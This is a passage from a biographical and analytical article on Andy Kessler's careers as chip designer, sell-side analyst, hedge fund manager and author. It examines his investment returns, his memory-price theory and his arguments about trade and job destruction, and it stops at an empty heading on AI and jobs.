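# Andy Kessler: chip designer, Wall Street analyst, hedge fund manager and Wall Street Journal columnist

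## How did a chip designer become a Wall Street analyst?

Andy Kessler, born in 1958, is an American writer on technology and markets. He writes "Inside View", a Wall Street Journal opinion column, and won the 2019 Gerald Loeb Award for commentary, a business journalism prize, according to the paper's short biography, *Andy Kessler*. Earlier in his career he designed chips at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, covered semiconductor companies as a stock analyst at two Wall Street firms, and co-founded Velocity Capital Management, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated private investment fund for wealthy people and institutions).

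Kessler (2004), in *How We Got Here*, a short history of technology and stock markets, supplies most of the dates below.

| Years | Occupation |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, Cornell University |
| 1981 | Master's degree in electrical engineering, University of Illinois |
| Early 1980s to 1985 | Chip designer and programmer, Bell Labs |
| 1985 to 1989 | Electronics and semiconductor analyst, PaineWebber |
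| 1989 to 1993 | Semiconductor analyst and technology strategist, Morgan Stanley |
| 1993 to about 1996 | Manager of a small venture fund, Unterberg Harris, San Francisco |
| About 1996 to 2001 | Co-founder and president, Velocity Capital Management |
| 2003 onwards | Author, later also columnist |

### Bell Labs

While in high school in New Jersey, Kessler and two friends built a computer around the Z80, an early microprocessor. It used a television as a screen, a cassette recorder to store programs, and 64 one-kilobit memory chips, for a total of eight kilobytes. They thought of starting a company, but their parents preferred that they go to college.

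At Bell Labs he joined the group that made modems, the devices that send data over telephone lines. He designed chips for them and wrote software to help design more chips. He also helped spend the department's leftover budget, according to his own uncorroborated account in a Mixergy interview, *The Dotcom Visionary Who Got Out At The Top*. Early each December someone would notice that the department was under budget and would lose the difference the following year. Kessler would offer to spend $1.5 million, ask for a day to do it, and order VAX minicomputers from Digital Equipment and large terminals from Tektronix. AT&T was then a regulated monopoly and recovered its costs from telephone customers, so in his telling grandmothers making long-distance calls paid for the equipment.

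Biographies often have Kessler at Bell Labs from 1980 to 1985, yet he took his master's degree in Illinois in 1981. The News-Gazette's *Andy Kessler*, a profile in its anniversary section on the university, also gives the 1981 date. A Bell Labs programme could explain the overlap. Scott Midkiff, a former employee, told Virginia Tech that technical staff had to hold a master's degree, and that the company would send new graduates to a university for a year on reduced pay. Aceso Under Glass' *The Boring Part of Bell Labs* (2025) describes the same programme, One Year on Campus, from the memories of other participants.

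Neither account mentions Kessler, and his own words suggest otherwise. He told Mixergy that he went to Illinois for graduate school "and when I left I worked at Bell Labs". He told The News-Gazette that he waited on tables at a sorority in Champaign for free food but no pay, which a student on a company salary would have had less need to do. It is more likely that he started at Bell Labs in 1981 and that the "5 years" in his biography were closer to four.

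### An engineer at PaineWebber

Kessler left Bell Labs, did some consulting, and came across an opening at PaineWebber, a New York brokerage, more or less by accident. The job was as a sell-side analyst, someone at a brokerage or investment bank who studies companies and advises the firm's clients on which shares to buy or sell. The clients, mostly fund managers such as Fidelity and Janus, seldom paid for the advice directly. Instead, they sent their trades through the brokers whose research they valued, and the commissions paid for the analysts.

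Kessler did not know what a balance sheet was when Bob Cornell hired him, but Cornell said he could teach him that. PaineWebber needed someone who could judge whether Intel, AMD or Motorola had the better technology, because each company promoted itself to investors and a financial analyst had little means of checking its claims. Kessler says he never learned the accounting especially well and that it hardly mattered, since any five-year forecast of Intel's earnings would be wrong within a month. That view is convenient for an engineer, but it does explain why PaineWebber hired him.

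Kessler's biography gives 1985 as the year he joined PaineWebber, but *Wall Street Meat*, a Publishers Weekly review of his memoir of these years, dates the job interview to 1986. A story from the memoir supports the earlier year. In *Silicon Valley Zelig*, a column for CNN/Money, Lashinsky (2003) recounts that Kessler, in his first days at PaineWebber, was in the room when John Sculley, then head of Apple, told analysts that Steve Jobs's days at the company were numbered. Jobs left Apple in September 1985.

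Kessler was working as an analyst by November 1988, when a Reuters report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Excess Chip Supplies Dim Industry Outlook* (1988), quoted "Andrew Kessler, an analyst for Paine Webber" on a fall in chip orders, which he judged "more of an adjustment" than a recession. His standing among his peers is harder to establish. His biography calls him an "All Star" analyst in the poll run by the magazine Institutional Investor, which the Taipei Times (2002) describes as a survey of money managers, so a high place would mean that clients rated his work. The claim is plausible but rests on his word. The biography gives no year or ranking, and the magazine's own name for its list is the All-America Research Team.

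### The ten-dollar chip

The analysts at neighbouring desks covered beverages, health care and coal. When Kessler told them his industry would grow 30 percent, they would ask why, when theirs were growing 3 percent. He spent years working out an answer, which became the basis of his investing and much of his writing.

It concerns memory chips. Every few years manufacturers brought out a new generation that held four times as much as the last and still sold for about $10. As chips went from one megabit to four, then 16, then 64, the price of a megabit fell from $10 to $2.50, then to about 63 cents, then to about 16 cents. Whether the industry's revenue grows or shrinks as prices fall depends on price elasticity, which is how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price.

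Suppose that customers buy 100 of the one-megabit chips, for $1,000 in all. The four-megabit chip then replaces it at the same $10. Four possible responses look like this:

| Megabits bought | Chips sold | Revenue | Change | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | $750 | down 25% | 0.79 |
| 400 | 100 | $1,000 | none | 1.00 |
| 600 | 150 | $1,500 | up 50% | 1.29 |
| 900 | 225 | $2,250 | up 125% | 1.58 |

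Revenue is price times quantity, so when the price of memory falls to a quarter of what it was, customers must buy more than four times as much for revenue to rise. If they buy only three times as much, revenue falls by a quarter. The last column gives the general case. If elasticity is a constant *e*, cutting the price to a quarter multiplies the quantity sold by 4 to the power *e* and revenue by 4 to the power (*e* − 1), so revenue grows when *e* is above 1.

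The bottom row is Kessler's own assumption. He writes in *How We Got Here* that if chip makers halved the price, customers would use three times as many chips. Halving the price twice would therefore cut it to a quarter and increase use ninefold.

People buy nine times as much of something because the lower price makes it useful for something new, not merely because it is cheap. Kessler's argument depends on this. His example is the iPhone. He says the 16 gigabytes of storage in a phone of about 2010 would have cost $16 billion in 1968. His book puts computer memory in the 1960s at around 20 cents a bit, which gives roughly $26 billion, so his figure is of the right order. Nobody in 1968 was looking for a way to carry that much memory in a pocket. The demand appeared when the price allowed it, and an analyst who simply extended the existing uses of memory would have missed it.

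Kessler himself reports two limits to the benefits of falling prices, watches and calculators. In 1973, when digital watches sold for more than $100, Intel bought the watchmaker Microma. As chips got cheaper, rivals flooded the market with cheaper watches, leaving Microma with expensive stock, and Intel sold the business in 1978. Calculators fell from over $100 to $20 in the same decade. At that price a maker must sell five times as many to keep its revenue the same, but most people want only one watch and one calculator. Kessler reports that Intel learned to sell the chip design and leave the finished product to others. Unlike a watch, a chip can go into the next new device.

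Even chips can fail the test for a year or two. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reported that memory prices fell sharply in early 1996 and that world revenue from integrated circuits dropped 6.3 percent that year. A glut can cut prices faster than new uses develop. Prices also sometimes rise. In late 2025 the price of some server memory tripled as the three main manufacturers turned their best factories over to memory for AI chips, according to *Intel Finally Admitted What Everybody Should Already Know*, a newsletter article by femisapien. Kessler's rule holds better over decades than over quarters. He knew this from his own job, because the industry rose for 18 months and then fell for 18 months, and his reputation rose and fell with it.

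### Morgan Stanley and the banking fees

In 1989 Kessler moved to Morgan Stanley, where he still covered semiconductors but also took part in investment banking, which involves raising money for companies and arranging deals, including first sales of shares to the public. He had dealt with large, established companies at PaineWebber, but now he met founders and directors of small private ones and helped decide which of them Morgan Stanley should take public. He says this taught him how hard it is to build a company.

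It also meant he both advised investors and helped banks sell shares to them. Kessler traces the bankers' need for analysts to Intel's share offering in 1971. A bank could sell new shares in Kraft with a few telephone calls because every investor understood its cheese business. Intel's executives had to visit investors and explain memory chips with diagrams, since nobody understood them. A technology offering needed someone believable to explain the product, and an analyst whom fund managers already trusted could do that.

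Commissions, which had paid for research, fell from 25 cents a share to under a penny in little more than a decade, according to Kessler's memoir as cited in *Wall Street Meat*, Tardiveau's review for the technology site Slashdot. Fees on initial public offerings stayed at 7 percent, which gave the banks involved $3.5 million on a $50 million offering. To earn that much from commissions, a broker would have had to trade 14 million shares at the old rate and 350 million at a penny.

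An analyst in that position has reasons to rate companies favorably. A company whose shares he has marked "sell" is unlikely to give his firm its next deal, and his bonus may depend on such deals. Investors get his report free and don't see these incentives. One sign of the incentives' effect is how rarely analysts said "sell". In March 2002, two years into the collapse of technology shares, Intel traded at almost 47 times its expected profits. The Taipei Times counted 20 analysts who rated it "buy", 11 who said "hold" and none who said "sell". The count doesn't show why any one analyst held his opinion, but 31 analysts judging independently would rarely all avoid "sell".

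### *Wall Street Meat*

Kessler published his memoir of these years, *Wall Street Meat: Jack Grubman, Frank Quattrone, Mary Meeker, Henry Blodget and Me*, in March 2003, when the four people it names were in the news. Grubman had worked with Kessler at PaineWebber and became the leading telecommunications analyst of the 1990s boom while at Salomon Smith Barney. Quattrone ran technology banking at Morgan Stanley and later at Credit Suisse First Boston. Meeker was Morgan Stanley's internet analyst, and Blodget was Merrill Lynch's.

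In Lashinsky's summary, Kessler portrays Grubman as a very clever blowhard who is always ready to punch someone, and Quattrone as a back-stabbing banker who understood how the business worked years before anyone else. Meeker feels rather than thinks about companies, and Blodget is intelligent and loves publicity but has no idea what happens when shares fall. The "meat" of the title is the analyst, whom the trading desk used when Kessler was at PaineWebber and bankers used from his time at Morgan Stanley onwards.

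A few weeks after publication, on April 28, 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer and other regulators completed a settlement of about $1.4 billion with ten firms, including Morgan Stanley. The regulators found that all ten had let bankers improperly influence research, and accused Merrill Lynch, Salomon Smith Barney and Credit Suisse First Boston of publishing fraudulent reports. Grubman paid $15 million and Blodget $4 million, and both accepted lifetime bans from the securities industry. Neither the firms nor the two men admitted or denied the charges.

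Kessler's book and the regulators agree on how the business was structured but differ on the individuals. The settlement banned much of the double role that Kessler had played, by keeping analysts out of bankers' sales pitches and cutting the tie between their pay and particular deals. Tardiveau concluded from the book that highly paid analysts are often clueless and only sometimes dishonest. The regulators, however, alleged that Blodget understood the problem, because he had disparaged companies in private e-mails while recommending their shares in public. They brought no case against Meeker, whom Kessler treats harshly. Quattrone was prosecuted separately for obstruction of justice, and an appeals court overturned his conviction in 2006. Kessler could describe how the system took shape, but he had left Wall Street research in 1993 and did not witness its worst years, as the conduct at issue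 dated mostly from 1999 to 2001.

Publishers Weekly made much the same complaint. Its reviewer found that the book relied too heavily on Kessler's old acquaintance with people who had since become famous, and that Blodget hardly appears. The reviewer also thought that Kessler risks overstating the case against Meeker and that his legal analysis is superficial, but wrongly called Quattrone an analyst. Lashinsky liked the book, and disclosed that he and Kessler sometimes ate together. Tardiveau, who claimed no knowledge of finance, warmly recommended it and found the first third spellbinding.

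Tardiveau also noticed that two pages appeared twice, almost word for word. Kessler had published the book himself. According to Techdirt's *Self Publishing Success Story* (2004), literary agents had told him that a regular publisher could not bring it out before late 2004, when the scandal would be old news. He set up Escape Velocity Press, named as a joke on his former hedge fund, and did the publicity himself. The book sold well enough for HarperBusiness to issue a paperback in 2004, with a foreword by Michael Lewis, who wrote *Liar's Poker*, and a new subtitle about Kessler's "narrow escape" from the stock market grinder.

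## How did Velocity Capital make its money, and why did it close?

By 1993 Kessler had spent eight years telling fund managers which technology shares to buy, usually after the companies had succeeded. In an interview around 2010, he told Mixergy that an analyst was left trying to predict "the last 20 percent move". He wanted to own shares that might rise tenfold, which meant buying earlier.

That year he moved to San Francisco and joined Unterberg Harris, a small investment bank, to run a venture fund. Venture funds buy stakes in private companies, aiming to sell them after the companies go public or are acquired. According to his author biography, the fund specialised in interactive media and invested in N2K, Exodus and Tut Systems. N2K sold music over the internet, Exodus ran data centres for other companies' websites, and Tut Systems made equipment for sending data quickly over ordinary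 telephone wire. Kessler calls it one of the early internet funds but gives no figure for its returns.

Kessler and Fred Kittler started Velocity in Palo Alto in 1996. Kittler had spent eleven years at J.P. Morgan Investment Management, six of them managing investments in small technology and health companies, according to Kando, a database of companies and investors. According to *Green Means Go*, an Institutional Investor article of about 2007 on Kittler's later career, the fund combined the two men's lines of work, putting most of its money into publicly traded technology shares and the rest into private start-ups. The partners could bet on young companies without the long commitments that venture capital usually requires.

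The partners applied Kessler's reasoning about memory chips to bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry in a second. In 1996 most homes reached the internet through a telephone modem, a device Kessler had once designed chips for. The partners expected faster connections to get cheap and new uses to appear each time the price fell, so they looked for companies that supplied bandwidth or, preferably, used it. Kessler admits the comparison has one weakness, which is that regulators influence the price of bandwidth but not the price of chips.

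The thesis may have been less clear in 1996 than it sounded in 2010. Publishers Weekly's review of *Running Money*, Kessler's 2004 memoir about the fund, describes him trying to attract investors "despite not having much of a game plan". *Running Money: A Hedge Fund Honcho Tells Tech Bubble Tales* (2005), a summary on the blog Nanobound, describes his pitch only as a promise to find companies with great long-term prospects, which any fund manager could have made.

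### Eleven million dollars

Velocity charged investors 1 percent of the money it managed each year and 20 percent of any profit. The partners planned to raise $100 million, so that the 1 percent would bring in $1 million a year to cover salaries and travel. They raised $11 million. One percent of that is $110,000, and Kessler recalls a legal bill of about twice as much.

They therefore depended on their 20 percent share of profits. A 10 percent gain on $11 million would have earned them $220,000 together, while a fifth of an $800 million profit is $160 million. Such fees reward large bets, because managers share in the gains and don't have to refund a fifth of the losses. Until the gains came, the partners lived on savings and expenses. They took no salary for two years, according to *Book report*, a reader's account of the memoir on the Early Retirement forum.

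About half of the $11 million came from a Swiss pharmaceuticals billionaire whom Kessler met on a flight from San Francisco to New York, and who already had money in several Silicon Valley venture funds. The rest came from executives and entrepreneurs the partners knew. Pitching to strangers mostly failed, even after the partners cut the presentation to five slides. They stopped when they noticed that people would invest on a friend's recommendation without meeting them. Pension funds and foundations later put in $10 million or $20 million at a time.

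### The two-dollar chip

Kessler's best story about the fund is about a company that the interview transcript calls "Elontech", almost certainly Elantec Semiconductor. Widescreen Review's *Elantec Semiconductor Is Shipping The Industry's First Integrated Write-Strategy Laser Driver Engine* (2000) describes Elantec as a Nasdaq company that made laser drivers, the chips that control the laser in a CD or DVD drive and allow it to write as well as read. Kessler remembers the chips costing "two bucks", and CDRinfo, a news site about disc drives, gives a price of $2.50 for one of Elantec's.

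The partners began buying Elantec shares in 1996 or 1997 at about $3 and hoped they would reach $6. They believed that every home would soon record television on rewritable DVDs, although the few such drives that existed cost $800 or more. Elantec was aiming at the same market. Electronic Design's *450-MHz Oscillator Chip Targets Optical Storage Uses* (1999) reports an Elantec chip for DVD players and recordable DVD drives. For a long time the share price stayed between $2.50 and $3.50, and Velocity built up a stake of about 10 percent. Elantec's managers eventually explained that DVD was some way off and that they were selling chips for rewritable CDs instead. The partners considered selling.

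Napster, a program for swapping music files, launched in June 1999, and people who had filled their computers with songs wanted to put them on discs. Kessler estimates that the share of new PCs with a rewritable CD drive rose from about 5 percent to 95 percent in nine months. Elantec's only competitor, Toshiba, also made drives, so rival drive makers did not want to buy from it, and Elantec took about 90 percent of the business. The partners almost sold their Elantec shares at $6 but eventually sold them at about $200, in an afternoon or two, to Fidelity and other mutual funds of the kind Kessler had once advised.

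A rise from $3 to $200 multiplies an investment by about 67. Kessler doesn't say how much the fund invested, but $3 million would have become $200 million, equal to a fifth of the fund at its largest. He gives the share prices from memory. The Nanobound summary puts the gain at 50 to 100 times, which is consistent with those prices, but the figure comes from his book, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

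The trade was also less clever than that summary suggests. By his own account, Kessler bought the shares at least two years before Napster existed, because of a product that hardly anyone was buying, and he claims only to have been "in the right ZIP code". In the summary, he saw that people would need to burn their songs onto discs while other investors were crowding into overpriced music sites.

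The claim is fair, and the investment took some skill. The partners looked for a cheap component whose sales would jump if a new use appeared, and they found one with a single weak competitor. Kessler visited three to five companies a day to find such shares, and even noted whether a finance director closed the door before talking. Napster was also the kind of new use that their thesis predicted cheaper bandwidth would make possible. But the size of the gain depended heavily on luck. If the partners had sold at $6, as they nearly did, the same research would only have doubled their money.

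### Winners and losers

RealNetworks was a more direct bet on bandwidth. Its software played sound, and later video, as the data arrived over the internet. Kessler knew the founder, Rob Glaser, from Glaser's time at Microsoft, and Velocity bought in privately about a year before the company went public. It held the shares for three or four years and made what he calls a terrific return. Institutional Investor also names RealNetworks as a source of the fund's gains.

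Other private investments included Inktomi, a search and web software company; Alteon WebSystems, which made switches for web traffic; and two chip makers, Centillium and Silicon Image. Kando lists Velocity among Silicon Image's investors but gives no amount. Such stakes were hard to sell. Silicon Image's *Third Amended and Restated Investors' Rights Agreement* (1998) barred private shareholders from demanding that the company register their shares for public sale until two years had passed or the company had been public for 90 days, whichever came first. Even then, the holders of half the eligible shares had to make the request together.

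The first private company Velocity backed failed. The partners had put in $500,000 to $700,000, and the chief executive had implied that all was well. Then he called to say he would miss the next day's payroll without another $100,000. They kept paying until they had put in about $1.2 million, and they recovered none of it. They also bought shares in a digital mapping company at $40, expecting them to reach $100, and sold at around $5.

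Kessler tried to limit such losses by varying the size of his holdings. He put about 10 percent of the portfolio into a company he felt sure of and half a percent or 1 percent into a doubtful one. If a 10 percent holding rises tenfold, it adds 90 percent to the portfolio's value, while twenty half-percent holdings that all go to zero reduce it by 10 percent. The method works only if some of the large holdings succeed, and a manager can't know beforehand which ones will. Kessler kept framed prospectuses in his office from companies he had backed privately that later went public, and he regarded each as a victory. One of the companies was Exodus, which filed for bankruptcy in September 2001.

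### Half a billion dollars, twice

By Kessler's account, Velocity held about $1 billion toward the end of 1999 and had gained 380 percent that year. Within two weeks, a group from Bahrain and another from Saudi Arabia each tried to invest $500 million. That would have doubled the fund, but the partners already had more money than they had ideas for investing it, and they would have had to buy Yahoo and Amazon at prices that worried them. Kessler remembered how hard it had been to raise $11 million when investors disliked technology, and he took it as a warning that they were now so eager. The partners refused both offers, and Kessler told Kittler that they should leave the business.

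Over the next 9 to 12 months, he says, the partners gave the money back, typically half of an investor's share at once and half six months later. Many of the investors wanted to stay in. The partners had promised to wire out $50 million or $100 million a month, so they had to sell regardless of what they thought of the market that week. Kessler credits this discipline for the timing of the sales, and calls the idea that he picked the top of the market "bogus".

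Institutional Investor reports that the partners started selling in November 2000 and finished by September 2001. That matches the ten months Kessler remembers, but the selling started almost a year after the two offers. The forum account of his memoir also puts the end of the liquidation just before September 11, 2001, so the magazine's dates are probably right and Kessler probably ran the events together in the interview. Velocity sold most of its shares into a falling market. The Nasdaq index had peaked in March 2000, was down by about a third by early November, and stood about two-thirds below its peak on September 10, 2001.

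Kessler had other reasons to stop. The fund could rise 20 percent in one month and fall 12 percent in the next, and in bad months some investors called to say that everything was going to zero. One morning it was down $150 million before breakfast. According to the Nanobound summary, he writes at the end of *Running Money* that he thought the information cycle was over. The fees may have mattered too. Many hedge funds have a "high-water mark", a rule that managers earn no share of profits after a loss until the fund has regained its old peak. If Velocity had one, the partners in 2001 faced years of working for only the 1 percent fee.

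### How good were the returns?

Hedge funds did not have to publish their results, and most of the figures for Velocity trace back to one of the two partners. Institutional Investor, which interviewed Kittler, reported a 1999 gain of 262 percent after fees. Kessler's figure is 380 percent, and the publisher's blurb for his memoir, reproduced by the bookseller Wonder Book, cites gains "close to four hundred percent".

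Fees explain part of the difference. If the fund gained 380 percent before fees, subtracting a 1 percent fee and then a fifth of the remaining gain leaves about 303 percent. The gain before fees must have been closer to 330 percent to leave 262 percent. The 262 percent figure is safer, and it is still three times the Nasdaq's 86 percent.

The figures for the fund's whole life vary more:

| Account | Money put in | Result |
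|---|---|---|
| Mixergy's introduction | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Kessler in the interview | About $80 million | Over $1 billion; investors got 5 to 10 times their money |
| Institutional Investor | $100 million | Over $900 million |
| Nanobound summary | About $20 million at launch, more later | Over $1 billion; about 50 percent a year |
| Forum account | Not given | 6 times investors' money; over 40 percent a year |

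None of the pairs of totals is enough to calculate an annual return, because the money arrived at different times. Suppose a fund raises $80 million and has $1 billion at the end of its fifth year. If all the money came on the first day, it grew by about 66 percent a year. If $11 million came on the first day and $69 million three years later, it grew by about 126 percent a year.

The forum account is the most coherent. Sixfold growth in five years works out to 43 percent a year, which fits "over 40 percent". But six times $80 million is $480 million, about half of the $1 billion. The partners' share of the profit would explain up to about $180 million of the gap. Falling prices during the sale probably explain much of the rest, since the $1 billion was the portfolio's value on paper.

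Most of the fund's return also came from one year, 1999. That year's 262 percent gain turned $1 into $3.62, so for a dollar to reach $6 over the fund's life, all the other years together had to add only about 66 percent. An investor who joined in January 1999 had $3.62 for each dollar invested by December, and needed another 38 percent to reach even five times his money in 2000, when the Nasdaq fell 39 percent. Kessler's statement that all his investors made 5 to 10 times their money can hardly be true of those who joined late.

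Closing the fund was still unusual. Kiplinger's *The Rocky Road for the Stars of '99* followed the mutual funds that had at least doubled in 1999. Six years later, about a quarter of them had closed or merged, and only 25 of the survivors had made money over the period, most by investing overseas. Velocity's investors seem to have been content. When Kittler started his next fund, Firelake, in 2002, some of them contributed to its first $18 million, and Kessler also invested.

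## What do his books say about technology, wealth and jobs?

Only part of *Running Money* (2004), Kessler's first book after *Wall Street Meat*, is about the hedge fund. According to Publishers Weekly, conversations with a mysterious "Mr. Zed" lead Kessler to study the Industrial Revolution and the origins of computer networks. He wanted to know how an investor could recognise a market that was about to transform an economy. His later books widen that question into a theory of how societies get rich and what happens to jobs as they do.

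*How We Got Here* tells the full history, from the steam engine to the microchip. Throughout, Kessler finds the pattern he knew from memory chips, in which prices fall and people find unplanned uses, with stock markets supplying the money to build more. The book forecasts no particular device, but the pattern implies that computing would keep getting cheaper and more widespread. Over the two decades to 2026 it did, despite the recent rise in memory prices.

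### Design at home, assembly abroad

In *Running Money* Kessler applies this thinking to trade, arguing that the United States does well to design things and let other countries make them, because most of the profit is in the design. Mauldin Economics, an investment publisher, retells his example of a $1,000 laptop. Intel makes a gross profit of $180 on its $200 chip, and Microsoft makes $99.99 on its $100 copy of Windows XP, so together they make about $280 on $300 of sales. In the same account, Toshiba makes at most 5 percent on a DVD player. If everyone else earned that rate on the remaining $700 of the laptop's price, they would share $35.

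The laptop arrives from Asia and adds to the American trade deficit, the amount by which imports exceed exports. But Kessler says the country runs a "margin surplus" because it sells high-profit goods and buys low-profit ones. He also argues, while admitting it is counterintuitive, that the dollars Americans spend on foreign goods develop the countries that make them, and that people there then invest in American intellectual property and the companies that own it.

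Gross profit makes Microsoft look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out the upfront cost of writing Windows. Operating margins include such costs, and the gap is still wide. Notable and Quotable's blog post *Andy Kessler on U.S. trade with Asia* (2025) reproduces a column against President Trump's trade policy, in which Kessler gives operating margins of 34 percent for Apple and 3 percent for Foxconn, which assembles the iPhone. His slogan for this division of labour is "we think, they sweat".

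The economist Steve Hanke explains the deficit through saving and investment rather than margins. A country's trade balance equals its saving minus its investment, so a country that invests more than it saves must run a deficit. Hanke finds that American deficits come mainly from government borrowing. He was not answering Kessler, and both accounts can be true, since the foreign money Kessler describes fills the gap between American saving and investment. But by Hanke's reasoning, higher margins would not shrink the deficit unless they also changed how much Americans save or invest. Kessler has shown which side of the trade is more profitable, but that does not settle whether the deficit matters.

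Kessler's slogan also treats Americans as one group, but the people who design phones are mostly not the people who used to assemble televisions. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that Chinese imports raised unemployment and lowered wages in the American regions most exposed to them. They estimated that those imports caused about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007.

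### Medicine and a talking toy

*The End of Medicine* (2006) applies the falling-price argument to health care. Doctors treat patients one at a time, so their work does not get cheaper with volume as chips do. Kessler expected scanners, blood tests and software to find heart disease and cancer before symptoms appeared, when treatment costs less, and to take over much of what doctors do. Some of these tools now exist. Since 2021 Grail has sold Americans a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers at once, and software helps radiologists read scans. But health spending has risen from about 16 percent of the American economy in 2006 to about 18 percent, and the country has more doctors than it had then.

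*Grumby* (2010) is a comic novel about an inventor who, as Kessler told Mixergy, shoves a Game Boy into a Furby, a furry talking toy. Cameras, microphones and a speaker turn the toy into a personal assistant that reads out appointments, answers questions and identifies people its owner has met before. The inventor's company later makes a deal with Oakley to build the same parts into sunglasses. Kessler thought that speech and face recognition would get cheaper just as memory had, and he expected an assistant without a screen in about ten years. Amazon's Echo, a talking speaker, came out in 2014, and in 2025 Meta began selling Oakley glasses with a camera, microphones and a voice assistant. Both are close to what he described. His idea that we would "get rid of the screen" has held up less well, since in 2026 most people still spend far more time looking at their phones than talking to them,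 although he allowed that people would always want a screen for jobs like comparing products.

### *Eat People*

The title of *Eat People* (2011) comes from the seventh of its twelve rules, "Be soylent–eat people", a joke about *Soylent Green*, a 1973 film in which a company makes food out of the dead. In an admiring review, also titled *Eat People*, Morris quotes Kessler's assurance that he is not suggesting "we actually eat anyone". Kessler wants to eliminate jobs. He thinks the best way to raise productivity (output per hour of work) is to write code that makes somebody's job unnecessary. He calls the entrepreneurs who do this "Free Radicals" and counts Rockefeller, Carnegie, Ford and Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, among them.

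*“Eat People” by Andy Kessler*, a review by a designer named Seah, lists all the rules, several of which come from the earlier books. "If it doesn't scale, it will get stale" restates the memory-chip argument as advice. "Waste what's abundant to make up for what's scarce" means entrepreneurs should use cheap steel or cheap computing freely if it saves time or human ingenuity. Kessler takes the idea that these two things are scarce from his friend George Gilder, a technology writer.

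Kessler's college roommate used to say "When in doubt, get horizontal" before passing out in front of the television. As a business rule, it means owning one layer of an industry and selling it to everyone. IBM once designed the chips, wrote the software and sold the mainframes. Intel and Microsoft each supplied one part of the personal computer and took the profits. Kessler's idea of a margin surplus applies the same rule to countries.

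The last two rules are in tension. The eleventh is to flood the market with copies of a digital product, because each extra copy costs almost nothing to make. But a seller who does this will struggle to charge for anything, and the twelfth rule is to create scarcity with a "virtual pipe", a channel that the seller controls. Kessler despises cable companies for living off their pipes. He would presumably reply that they owe theirs to the government. His tenth rule is to be a "market entrepreneur" and attack "political" ones, who depend on official favour.

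### Creators and servers

To decide which jobs to eliminate, Kessler divides workers into creators and servers. beSpacific's *WSJ*, an extract from his Wall Street Journal column of February 2011, gives the definition. Creators drive productivity by writing code, designing chips, creating drugs or running search engines. Servers build homes, provide food, give legal advice or work at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and machines will replace many of them. The column also names five kinds of server whose jobs he thinks are in danger:

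| Kessler's name | What they do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppers | Move goods or information around | Motor vehicle department clerks |
| Supersloppers | Sell prestige at a high price | Sellers of Rolex watches |
| Sponges | Hold jobs protected by an entrance test | Lawyers, real estate brokers |
| Slimers | Take a cut of financial transactions | Stock traders |
| Thieves | Profit from a government mandate | Phone and cable companies, asbestos inspectors |

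Kessler's own career doesn't fit neatly into his categories. Designing chips at Bell Labs made him a "creator", but he was working for a telephone monopoly, which he classes as a "thief". He then spent years on Wall Street among people he calls "slimers". In an interview with The Objective Standard, he described his time in finance more kindly, as "providing capital to creators".

The law professor Larry Ribstein (2011), in *Lawyers as sponges and thieves*, largely agreed with the column but objected that better software will not remove the protection a licence gives lawyers. He suggested that companies selling legal software would lobby to change the rules. Kessler had pointed to programs that search millions of documents for a lawsuit, work for which lawyers charged hundreds of dollars an hour, and told readers to "watch enrollment dwindle in law schools and medical schools". First-year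 enrolment at American law schools fell by more than a quarter between 2010 and 2015, but a weak job market and the cost of tuition explain that better than software does, and enrolment has since partly recovered. Medical schools have more students than they had in 2011.

Reviewers of *Eat People* (2011) disliked the tone more than the economics. The Week quotes Beth Luberecki of the Washington Post, who thought that in the political climate of 2011 Kessler might be promoting something worse than cannibalism. Publishers Weekly's reviewer found useful advice beneath a "derisive ideology" but thought most of the advice was available elsewhere.

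### Staples and the missing millions

In July 2012, Kessler argued that destroying jobs creates more of them. Mitt Romney was running for president, and people were arguing over how many jobs his investment firm, Bain Capital, had created by backing the office-supply chain Staples, with estimates from 252 to 88,000. In *The Incredible Bain Jobs Machine* (2012), a column republished by SiliconANGLE, Kessler wrote that Staples had probably destroyed 100,000 jobs "while creating millions of new ones". The lost jobs belonged to distributors and brokers who charged high markups on paper, while the new ones were at small businesses that could now buy supplies cheaply and expand.

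He says productivity creates jobs in three ways. First, the inventor of a new product hires people to make and sell it. Second, the product becomes a platform for other businesses. Adobe's software, for example, made typesetting obsolete but let millions of people publish cheaply. Third, lower prices leave customers with money to spend. Someone who buys a $500 tablet instead of a $5,000 computer has $4,500 for other things, and investors will fund the businesses that supply them.

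This last effect works even when price elasticity is low. Seah explains productivity with a worker who makes 20 hamburgers an hour instead of 10. If customers buy twice as many at the lower price, every cook keeps his job. If they buy no more than before, half the cooks lose their jobs, but customers have money left over, and spending it creates work for other people.

Kessler's reasoning is sound, but his Staples numbers are not, and he gives no source for them. That January, Fortune (2012) had pointed out that private equity firms can hardly track the jobs they create or destroy at companies they own. Jobs at those companies' customers are even harder to count. "Millions" of jobs must mean at least two million, or 1,000 for each of the chain's 2,000 stores. Staples then had sales of about $25 billion a year. If its customers saved $5 billion a year by shopping there, that would pay for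 100,000 jobs at $50,000 each, about as many as Kessler says were lost.

He also claims that the process "always, always creates jobs". When he wrote this, four years after the financial crisis, unemployment was 8.2 percent, and he blamed unions, regulation and the tax code for slowing productivity. If every bad year is blamed on such obstacles, no unemployment figure can be evidence against his theory.

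### What displaced workers lose

In the same argument about Bain, according to Fortune, the economist Paul Krugman had conceded that it was wrong to accuse Romney of destroying jobs. He complained instead that Romney and his colleagues had destroyed good jobs. Seah reports Kessler's reply that a displaced worker will find a better job over the long term. Without such progress, Kessler says, we would all be "picking artichokes for a living".

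For people who lose long-held jobs, the evidence is against him. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied workers in Pennsylvania who lost such jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s. Six years later, the workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they could otherwise have expected. In 2011 Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that American men lost 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the long run if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6 percent. The loss was 2.8 years if unemployment was above 8 percent, as it was when Kessler wrote about Staples. These layoffs had many causes besides technology, and young workers who change jobs easily lose much less. Society can still benefit overall, as Kessler says, but the cook who loses his job and the person who gets the new one are often different people. Seah, who enjoyed the book, called rising living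 standards "not much of a consolation prize" for those hurt most.

### AI and jobs

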